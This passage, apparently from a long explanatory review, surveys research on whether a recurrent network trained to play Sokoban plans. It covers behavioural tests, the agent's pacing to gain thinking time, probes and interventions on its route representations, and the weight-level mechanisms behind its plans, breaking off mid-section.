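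g = r¹ + γ¹( r² + γ²( … + γᵏ⁻¹( rᵏ + γᵏ vᵏ ) … ) )

Only the total g has to match what happens in the environment, so a single internal step could stand for a walk down a whole corridor. In one experiment, the predictron had to predict which squares of a 13 × 13 maze a fixed policy would visit. Its training examples showed only completed paths, yet it built each path piece by piece from the starting square over its internal steps, and used fewer steps for easier paths. The predictron evaluates what will happen under a given policy, which is only one part of planning, and does not choose actions.

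Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built more of the model into their agent than the other groups did, but left more of the evaluation to training. They trained a model to predict the next image and reward in Sokoban, then froze it and used it to simulate one future for each possible first action. A second network, the rollout encoder, summarizes each simulated future for the policy. Training determines what the encoder extracts, because no formula adds up the predicted rewards. With five-step simulations, the agent solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for a standard network and 70% for a larger one.

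They also tried replacing the encoder with an explicit estimate of each action's return. This agent did about as well as the standard network when the model was accurate, but its performance collapsed when the model was less accurate. The less accurate model barely affected the agent with the encoder. Agents whose model predicted images but no rewards learned much more slowly, but came close to the original agent's performance after three billion steps. An agent can therefore learn to use simulated futures well without predicted rewards, although its encoder may learn to recognise promising futures by itself.

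### A network with no planner in it

Tamar and colleagues built a planner into their network because ordinary convolutional networks could learn a set of mazes but did badly on new ones. They acknowledged that a network without a planner could in principle learn every case, given enough examples and capacity, but thought this would often be impractical. Guez and colleagues designed the DRC to test whether a general-purpose network could do better.

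Its first part, the encoder, is a pair of convolutional layers that reduces an image of the game to a 10 × 10 grid with 32 numbers for each square of the board. Above it are three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps a memory and learns when to overwrite it. In a ConvLSTM the memory has the layout of a map, and convolutions compute the updates:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

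Here c is the memory, h is the layer's output, j is proposed new content, and ⊙ multiplies two maps entry by entry. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory the layer keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it outputs. The layer computes the gates and j from the encoded image, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), an analysis of a trained DRC, lists six sets of 32 maps per layer, one for each letter in these equations.

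One pass through the three layers is a **tick**. The network runs three ticks for each action, using the same weights and encoded image each time. At every tick, the bottom layer also receives the top layer's latest output. Each action therefore follows nine layers of computation in sequence. The memory carries over to the next action, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

The convolutions have 3 × 3 windows, so they move information at most one square per layer, or nine squares per action. A shortcut called pool-and-inject avoids this limit. It takes the average and maximum of each map over the whole board, combines them using learned weights, and makes the result available at every square on the next tick. Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without this shortcut learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

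After the third tick, a layer of 256 units combines the top layer's output with the encoded image and feeds the policy and value heads.

The DRC's design suits planning on a grid in some respects. Like a value iteration network, it repeats a convolution over a map of the board, so it could in principle learn to do something similar. The map-shaped memory helps in Sokoban. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary LSTM of the same depth and number of ticks, the share of levels solved after a billion training steps dropped from 99% to 74%.

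### Three tests of behaviour

Guez and colleagues measured planning by looking for three effects. An agent that plans should handle situations it has never encountered, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when it has more time to compute before acting.

Sokoban suits these tests because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues generated levels with four boxes and kept the test levels separate from the 900,000 training levels. The table gives the share of test levels that each network solved.

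| Network | Parameters (millions) | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, not recurrent) | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
| Ordinary LSTM | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with planning structure ended up performing worse than the plain convolutional network. This is weaker evidence against built-in planning than it seems, partly because the value iteration network was tiny and its value map has one entry per square, whereas a Sokoban state includes the positions of all the boxes. On a 32 × 32 grid navigation task, which suits its design, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly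 ahead, at 99% to 97%. The imagination-augmented agent also did better in the original work, reaching over 90% with 15-step simulations. Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to their fixed set of training levels and to training the model alongside the agent instead of beforehand.

In a further test of generalisation, on levels with up to seven boxes, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. Weber and colleagues' agent had lost 34% in the same kind of test.

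To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained new networks on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the DRC did 6.5% better on its training levels than on new ones, while the gap for the smaller version was 33.5%. The larger network therefore memorised less, although one might expect it to memorise more. With 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer levels, even among those they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect that a small set contains too few easy levels for an agent to learn from before it meets harder ones.

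To test the effect of extra thinking time, the researchers left the weights unchanged and froze the player for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC received the same image at every step and kept computing. This raised its success rate by about 5% on levels of medium difficulty, while an ordinary LSTM showed no such improvement. The gain is small, but the network received no new information or training during those steps, so the gain must have come from the additional computation.

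The 99% in the table is weaker evidence of planning than the results on harder levels, because most ordinary levels evidently need little or no planning. A much weaker agent with a single layer and a single tick solved about 95% of them, even though the experimenters wiped its memory before every action, so it could not carry an unfinished plan forward. Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels by discarding every level that this agent could solve in ten attempts. The best DRCs solved 95% of medium levels and 80% of hard ones.

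The repeated ticks are not essential either. A version with nine different layers and one tick learned more slowly but reached 94% on medium levels after a billion steps, compared with 91.5% for the standard DRC. One layer that ran for nine ticks did worse than three layers with three ticks each, so the amount of computation per action and the variety of layers both seem to matter. Explicit search could still solve more of the hardest levels. Levin Tree Search, guided by a small trained DRC, solved 94% of them in ten hours, while the nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

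### Pacing before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC in nearly the same way and looked more closely at how it uses extra time. Six "thinking steps", in which the player stands still while the network computes, raised its success rate by 4.7%. The rate dipped slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra steps helped most on levels with longer solutions.

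They also compared the timing of pushes on the levels that the network solved only with thinking steps. Without the thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest of the level. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the work, calls the network "greedy by default". The network took the immediate reward for the first box before it had found a way to place the others.

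Taufeeque and colleagues then noticed that, near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box and returns to the square it left. The circle changes nothing on the board, but each step gives the network three more ticks of computation. This is a fairly safe way to delay because walking, unlike many pushes, can be reversed. It can also be worth the penalty of 0.1 per step. A six-step detour loses 0.6, while solving a level earns 10 and ends the step penalties, so a modest improvement in the chance of success makes up for the loss.

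To test whether circling gives the agent time to finish computing, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, as one would expect if it circles because its computation is unfinished. An agent that circled out of habit would presumably still do so after the wait. In another test, they stopped the agent just before it began a circle and gave it as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, about the median solution length.

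The original agent could not stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move, and they tried several penalty sizes. The smaller the penalty, the more waiting replaced circling, while the total number of idle steps stayed roughly constant. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, which makes this result a little harder to interpret than the others. Probes of the network's activations also suggested that its plan changed faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere.

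These tests are good evidence that pacing provides useful computing time and that training encouraged it. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the behaviour purposeful and deliberate, which the tests do not establish. The network might keep the player walking until the activation for some push becomes strong enough, without representing pacing as a way to gain computing time. Training would reinforce that rule wherever it prevented serious mistakes.

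### What more computation can buy

Sokoban is a single game, and the DRC needs a view of the whole board. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ask more generally what a policy gains from more computing time with the same number of parameters. They treat a policy as a program that receives an n-bit description of the state and must output an action within a time limit.

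Their first theorem compares two time limits, t(n) and g(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). For example, take t(n) = n³ and g(n) = n². Under the theorem, some task has an optimal policy that runs in time of order t(n), while every policy limited to time g(n) does arbitrarily worse. The proof assumes a cap on program length and adapts a classic result of complexity theory, that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

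A further theorem shows that, for some tasks, the best policy under the tighter limit matches the optimal policy on all the training problems but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones. Intuitively, a policy without enough time to run the correct algorithm will learn heuristics that happen to work in training. A perfect score on problems like those in training therefore can't show whether an agent has learned the algorithm or the heuristics.

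For the experiments, Ghugare and colleagues used a simple recurrent block that updates its memory c by

c ← f ⊙ c + (1 − f) ⊙ I

where f is a gate and I is new content computed from the input and the present memory. Running the block more times adds computation but no parameters. Over 31 tasks, more repetitions generally improved performance, and on the discrete puzzles it often peaked at five. On the continuous control tasks the improvement was large mainly where the agent had to reason over many steps, and small in navigation.

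Some tests used longer problems than those in training. In a box-moving game similar to Sokoban, for example, agents trained on levels with only some of the boxes out of place and then faced levels with all of them out of place. The recurrent policy learned faster than ordinary feedforward networks and deep ResNets on all five tasks of this kind and finished ahead on four, although some of those networks had up to five times as many parameters. Its biggest lead was on a 4 × 4 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours.

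These results make it less likely that the DRC's gains from extra ticks are peculiar to Sokoban. They don't show that the extra computation is planning. The theorems guarantee that more computation of some kind improves performance on some tasks, but they don't establish whether Sokoban is one of those tasks or what the extra computation does.

### Could repeated heuristics do the same?

Bush and colleagues point out that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero has an explicit model and search. They ask whether the DRC plans or only follows "complex learned heuristics". More thinking time would not help an agent that relied on fixed reflexes, but it could help one that applied heuristics over and over.

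For example, a network can solve a maze with no loops by repeatedly filling in every open square that has walls on three sides and is neither the start nor the exit. Each repetition shortens every dead end by one square, until only the route from start to exit remains for the agent to follow. A single small convolution can apply this rule, since it only has to count the walls next to each square.

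This procedure would pass all three of Guez and colleagues' tests. It works on new mazes of any size, and a network would have few weights to learn. It also benefits from thinking time, because an agent that sets off too soon may walk into a dead end that the rule has not yet filled. Training could even teach such an agent to pace while it waits. Yet the procedure never proposes a route, predicts a return or compares two alternatives. Guez and colleagues would presumably still count this as planning, but under Bush and colleagues' definition it is doubtful at best that the agent plans.

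Sokoban has no known rule this simple, and a DRC without search would need many rules, such as ones for avoiding corners, keeping a path open behind a box, and changing a route when another box blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. One of their reasons is that the DRC's need for thinking time did not vary across levels in the same way as the number of positions examined by A\*, a classical search algorithm. They acknowledge that the DRC might search with a different heuristic, and that most of their evidence fits either search or the gradual refinement of one plan.

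Performance on larger levels is similarly hard to interpret. The DRC's output layers accept only a 10 × 10 board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with simple readouts that work on a board of any size. The modified network solved some levels with three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of memorised positions. On a series of long but straightforward zigzag levels, it succeeded up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much thinking time it had. A search algorithm with enough memory would have solved the larger zigzags too, but either a planner with limited memory or a set of heuristics could fail in the same way.

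A behavioural test can rule out a particular heuristic, but someone can always propose another that passes. Asking whether the network is "just" repeating local rules doesn't help either, because value iteration, a planning algorithm, also repeats a local rule. In each sweep, it sets every square's number to the best of its neighbours' numbers, discounted. This amounts to planning because the numbers represent how much reward the agent can expect from each square, and the agent's choices depend on them.

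An experimenter can check this by changing the numbers. In the five-square corridor, an agent on square 2 steps right because the value of square 3 is 0.9. If the experimenter lowers that value to 0.1, the score for right falls to 0.09 while the score for left stays at 0.66, so the agent turns around even though the corridor is the same. The dead-end rule has no such number to lower, because a square is either filled in or open. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues therefore used probes to read the DRC's activations, and also changed them.

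## How does the Sokoban network form and choose its plans?

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and tries to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player moves one square up, down, left or right at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes. The agents described here receive a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small penalty for each step.

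To push a box left, the player must stand on its right, so a box against the right-hand edge can never leave that edge, and a box in a corner can never move again. Other irreversible mistakes are harder to spot. For example, a corridor with a single entrance might have a target on the entrance square, a box next to that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward of 1 straight away, but the box then blocks the corridor and the level is lost. The player has to push the near box aside and enter the corridor first, so it must take the far end into account before the first push. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, as Bush and colleagues note, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

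Most of the evidence about plans inside the DRC comes from two studies, each of a separately trained network. Both networks have three layers and run three ticks per action, but they differ in other ways, so a detail found in one may not hold in the other.

| | Bush and colleagues | *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 × 8 grid of symbols | 10 × 10 colour image, with walls around the edge |
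| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Cost of a step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| New ordinary levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Activations studied | Each layer's memory, c | Each layer's output, h |

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues began by guessing how this network might represent a plan. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the neighbouring squares, so a network might record the future of each square separately. They defined two concepts for each square. **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

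Suppose a box is on the first of four squares in a row, the target is on the fourth, and the agent pushes the box straight there. Before the first push, Box Push Direction is "right" on the first three squares and "never" on the target. After the push, the first square changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can assign them until the episode is over. If a probe can read them from the activations early in a level, the network holds information about its own future behaviour.

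Each layer's memory has 32 numbers for every square. The smallest probe, called 1x1, receives only those 32 numbers, g, and computes a score for each value k of a concept:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. Training sets the five vectors wₖ, 160 numbers in all, so the probe has little capacity to compute a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained probes whose only input was what was on the board at the same square. They also tried 3x3 probes, whose input includes the eight surrounding squares.

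Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that were right with the share of true cases that it found. Macro F1 is the average over the five values, and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaging the scores they report for each value gives these results:

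| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The low scores of the board-only 1x1 probes are expected, because a single square contains little information about where a box will go. Widening the probes doubles the board-only scores but adds little to the others, so the network has already collected most of the relevant information at the square's own position in its memory. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the work, Bush suggests that the DRC's map-shaped memory encouraged this arrangement, and that the resulting representation captures enough to serve as a world model without describing all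 of the game's dynamics.

The network's plan resembles a map with arrows on it more than a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the 1x1 probes, but they did only modestly better than probes that saw only the board. A map leaves out some of the order of the moves. For example, a map with routes for three boxes doesn't directly show which box the agent will push first.

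### How the arrows change

Applying a probe to every square produces the whole map. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, and often make up a complete solution early in the level. Some arrows are wrong, more often in the agent's own path than in the boxes' routes, but later steps usually correct them. Bush and colleagues think the network mainly works out where the boxes should go and then fills in the agent's path.

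Bush and colleagues also applied the probes after each tick in levels they had designed by hand. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met. Several routes often grew during the same tick. They describe this as parallelised bidirectional search. MuZero's tree search only works forwards from the current position. Searching from both ends suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

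Some routes changed after they had formed. In one level, the arrows first sent a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent couldn't have reached the side it needed to push from next. After a few more ticks, the arrows showed a longer route. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the other box's route soon switched to a different one. Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is the second of their three conditions for planning. However, these are selected examples and don't show how often the network makes such corrections.

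In a broader test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks in every layer. This score measures how well the probes' arrows match what the agent later did, so it would rise if the network settled on any route, good or bad. But extra time also helps the agent solve more levels, so at least some of the change must come from better plans.

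Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test with the corridor puzzle, using 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at length 6, two at 10 and three at 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When it got there, the plan for the near box changed from pushing it onto the target to pushing it aside. The time needed grew with the distance the path had to cover, as expected if the network was using the ticks to extend it.

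The researchers also changed the walls in the middle of a level. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another one in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five examples. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. The network also formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with no agent, where no action could have any effect, though it sometimes lost those routes after many steps.

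### Making the agent take the long way

A probe can decode information that the network does not use. To find out whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. The vector wₖ that a probe uses to recognise a value can also serve to write that value into the memory, by adding it to the activations at a square:

g ← g + wₖ

The researchers designed two sets of 200 levels. In the first, the agent could take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In the second, it could push one box to its target along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the shorter option in both sets. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had taken it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the whole level using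 the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate over five probes and the standard deviation.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
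| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly well, probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. Their results also varied enormously between sets, which makes the baseline imprecise. The trained vectors were still much better at steering the agent's own path in every layer. For box routes, the evidence is strong in layer 3 and weakest in layer 1, where the difference between trained and random vectors is about 25 percentage points. Probes also found the new route in the network's memory after the intervention, so the agent did not just stumble onto the long route with its plan unchanged.

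The interventions worked less well without the "never" vectors, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network relies more on which squares to avoid when it plans the agent's path than when it plans box routes.

Interventions could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, it solved none of another 200 corridor levels. Adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box aside, enabled it to solve levels it had failed. In layer 2, the agent's arrow worked very well and the box's arrow did no better than a random vector, but in layer 3 the box's arrow worked much better than the agent's. One explanation is that the network detects conflicts between the two kinds of route in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and changes the box routes in layer 3.

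Bush and colleagues then looked at when these abilities arise in training. They saved the network after every million of the first 50 million steps, trained new probes on each saved version, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each version could solve only with five thinking steps. The probes' performance correlated strongly with this count, and the network gained reliably from extra time only after it had formed good representations of both concepts. Many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence on its own. More direct evidence is that the versions that could use thinking steps to improve their plans also solved more levels with them.

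### Reading the plan without a probe

These experiments show that the network has plans and that the plans guide the agent. The evidence that it builds them by search comes mainly from watching the arrows change. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and three co-authors looked for the weights that cause those changes in the network from the 2024 study of pacing.

A **channel** is one of the 32 maps in a layer's output. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many contain the plan in a form that can be read without a probe. For example, one channel is strongly active on squares from which a box will move down, and another on squares from which a box will move right. Some of these channels mark a move with a negative number, and many are shifted by a square or so relative to the board. The researchers corrected for the shifts before comparing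 the channels.

| Type of channel | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, on the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, on every square |
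| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types, 59 channels in all, are the **path channels**. Several of them represent the same direction, partly because some are short-term, marking moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others are long-term, marking moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. The short-term "right" channel marks the first move and inhibits the short-term "down" channel on that square. Meanwhile, the long-term "down" channel stores the second move. Once the first box has gone, the inhibition ends and the stored activation passes into the short-term "down" channel.

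To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute its activation from the current observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. Most of the memory the network needs for these levels is therefore in the path channels, though the other channels contribute something.

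The researchers also edited channels at 10,000 moments in various levels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the pooled next-action channels succeeded 99.7% of the time, and edits to the grid next-action channels succeeded 98.9% of the time. These channels are so close to the network's output that their high success rates provide little evidence about planning. The rates for box-movement channels (86.3%) and for box- and agent-movement channels together (88.1%) are more relevant. Agent-movement channels alone scored 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers had not excluded pushes.

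Probes scored 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement in the same test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but does not cause it, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion seems too broad, since Bush and colleagues used their probes to steer the agent along a whole route in up to 98.8% of levels. They studied a different network and offered the agent a workable alternative route, whereas the later test required an arbitrary move at an arbitrary moment. Reading the channels directly is still simpler, and it lets researchers trace the plan back to the weights.

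### How a route grows

The encoder produces the first pieces of a route. It has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine its weights with those of the next layer into a single 9 × 9 filter that maps the image to a path channel. In a "down" channel, for example, this filter activates a few squares below a box, where a push down would take it, and above a target, from which a push down would move a box towards it. The same weights apply everywhere on the board, so routes start at all boxes and targets simultaneously. One of the "right" channels, however, starts routes only at boxes and at the agent.

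**Plan extension kernels** then lengthen the pieces. They are 3 × 3 windows of weights connecting the path channels from one round of computation to the next. In an idealised form, the "right" channel R changes on square i roughly like this:

R(i) ← a R(left of i) + b R(right of i) + c D(above i) + …

The first term extends a route forwards. If a box will move right from the square to the left of i, it will arrive on i and could then continue right. The second term extends a route backwards from a target in the same way. The third term makes a turn. A box that moves down from the square above i also arrives on i, and the "down" channel, D, passes its activation to R. The weights for straight extension are larger than those for turns, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

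These weights contain part of a transition model, which records what each action leads to. Of the agents in the corridor, only the model-based one had such a model. The window for "right" extends to the left because a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The network needed this fact to draw routes, although nobody trained it to predict positions. Other weights add negative activation at walls, which keeps impossible moves out of the plan. Negative activation also stops a route from extending past its target.

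### From two equal routes to one move

Suppose a box is at the top left of an open area and its target is at the bottom right. Pushing the box down and then right is exactly as good as pushing it right and then down. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces what happens in a level like this.

By the second tick, the encoder has started both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels extend the pieces of each route from the box and the target, while the turn kernels carry them around the corners. Signals from walls and the target stop the pieces from extending too far.

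Meanwhile the two directions compete on the box's square. Each short-term box channel strengthens itself there and weakens the channels for other directions. The researchers call this a **winner-takes-all** mechanism, because a small initial lead grows until only one direction is left. Here the lead comes from the weights rather than from the level. The "down" channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, so it wins by the sixth tick, at the end of the agent's second step. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network did not settle on either.

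The network then converts the winning route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so an agent-movement channel copies the box's "down" channel shifted one square up. Agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's position to the place where the push begins. The grid next-action channels then pick out the direction planned for the agent's current square. Pooling spreads that direction over the whole board, and the final layers use it to select the action, which is "down" when the agent reaches the square above the box.

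The image after the push shows the box and the agent in new positions. The encoder's weights for the box and agent cancel the activation that marked the completed move. The network therefore erases each move from the plan as the agent carries it out, and keeps the remaining moves for later steps.

### Abandoning a bad route

Extension kernels spread negative activation as well as positive. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activation there can travel back along the route, weakening it square by square so that an alternative can replace it.

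In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It goes up because the weights for going straight are larger. It then meets a wall, turns right and runs into a second wall. Strong negative activation appears at the second wall and spreads back to the junction, where it weakens the upward direction until the other direction takes over. The new route eventually meets the piece growing from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

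The researchers repeated this intervention on 512 levels. They looked for moments when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative, and made the neighbour's activation positive instead. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. So when a square is removed from a long-term plan, negative activation from a neighbour is usually the cause. In short-term channels, about half of the drops apparently have other causes. The researchers point out that negative activation in these channels is also involved in the competition between directions and in rules for avoiding deadlocks.

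A textbook search program backtracks by returning to a saved position and trying the next option on its list. The DRC has no such list, but it can return to a rejected direction because the weights that activated that direction still act on it when the competing direction weakens. Like filling in the dead ends of a maze, this relies on a local rule. But the network proposes a route before it removes one, and the two routes compete through graded activations that an experimenter can raise or lower. This comes closer than the dead-end rule to meeting Bush and colleagues' condition that an agent evaluate its plans. The evidence from the weights is still mostly about whether the path is clear, and routes can fail for reasons other than walls.

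### Larger boards, earlier training and other networks

If extension kernels build the routes, strengthening them should help on boards where the routes are too long for the network. On large boards, activation in the path channels faded as a route grew, and the plan rarely got beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, which never required longer plans. When the researchers multiplied by 1.2 the weights that each layer uses to update its memory from the layers' outputs, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 instead of 15 × 15. It also solved a version of the backtracking level up to 40 × 40, although the original network had failed at 30 × 30. Its earlier failures therefore don't show that it had only memorised small boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

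Saved versions of the network show when the winner-takes-all structure appeared. The researchers compared the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, s, with the average weight to the channels of other directions, x:

(s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

The result is +1 when every direction strengthens itself and inhibits the others, and −1 in the reverse case. It started near −1 and reached +1 after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The weights grew stronger after that, but the pattern stayed the same. Bush and colleagues found that their network's plan representations formed mostly within the first 50 million steps, so both networks seem to have learned the basics of planning early.

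The researchers also trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights. An automatic procedure found about 27 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels per network, including both short-term and long-term ones. It also found similar extension kernels, and most networks had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The procedure is rough, since its labels for movement channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7% on the original network. Still, these findings make it unlikely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run. All five networks share the same design and game, which may favour this solution.

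### What remains unexplained

The explanation based on the network's weights is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and their labels for the rest are approximate. A simple model based on the board and future moves predicted channel activations with an average correlation of 66% for box-movement channels and 51% for agent-movement channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because the model could not represent rejected routes or gradual changes. The regular-looking extension kernels are averages, and many individual kernels look different.

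The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves on to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers do not yet know how or when the network switches between boxes. A map of routes does not specify this order, and winner-takes-all inhibition selects between directions on one square, not between boxes. So this inhibition also does not obviously explain how the network changes its plan for one box to free a target that another box needs, as happened in Bush and colleagues' examples.

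Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering the shape of an obstacle, sometimes change which plan the network adopts, even when they don't affect which plan is best.

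## Does the Sokoban network compute values and pursue an objective?

When two routes compete on a box's square, the box takes the route with the stronger activation. Most planners use a value estimate to make that choice. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the path-channel activations play a similar role, acting like a Q function. The paper also claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for options that score high on an objective it represents internally. Both claims go beyond the finding that the network forms and revises plans, and there is less evidence for them.

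### Route strength as a score

Every search program needs a way to choose between plans, and an appendix to the paper compares several. A\* compares finished plans by their actual length. Stockfish, a chess program, applies a learned evaluation function to the final position of each line of play. MuZero passes estimated values back up its search tree to the moves available now.

The Sokoban network's path channels resemble the Q maps of a value iteration network. Positive activation starts at targets and negative activation at obstacles. Both spread along the routes, and the network takes the route with the higher activation. On this account, a high number for "right" on a box's square means roughly that pushing the box right starts a route to a target, and a negative number means that the route runs into an obstacle.

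The paper qualifies the comparison in two ways. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but the activations don't include this penalty. The winner-takes-all kernels are also biased between directions, so "down" can beat an equally good "right", whereas a correct Q function would give both pushes the same value.

Another difference is that values in value iteration spread only backwards from a reward, while activation in the path channels also spreads forwards from boxes. The square to the right of a box can become active in a "right" channel before any route links that square to a target. At that point, the activation indicates only that the box could go that way.

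### A long route beats a short one

The network usually finds the shortest route for a box, which looks like an effect of the step cost, but the researchers suspected that it picks whichever route it completes first. They tested this on one level with two routes from a box to its target, 13 and 7 squares long. They wrote nearly complete versions of both routes into the network's starting hidden state and let it finish them.

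| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | The 13-square route |
| 3 | 2 | The 7-square route |

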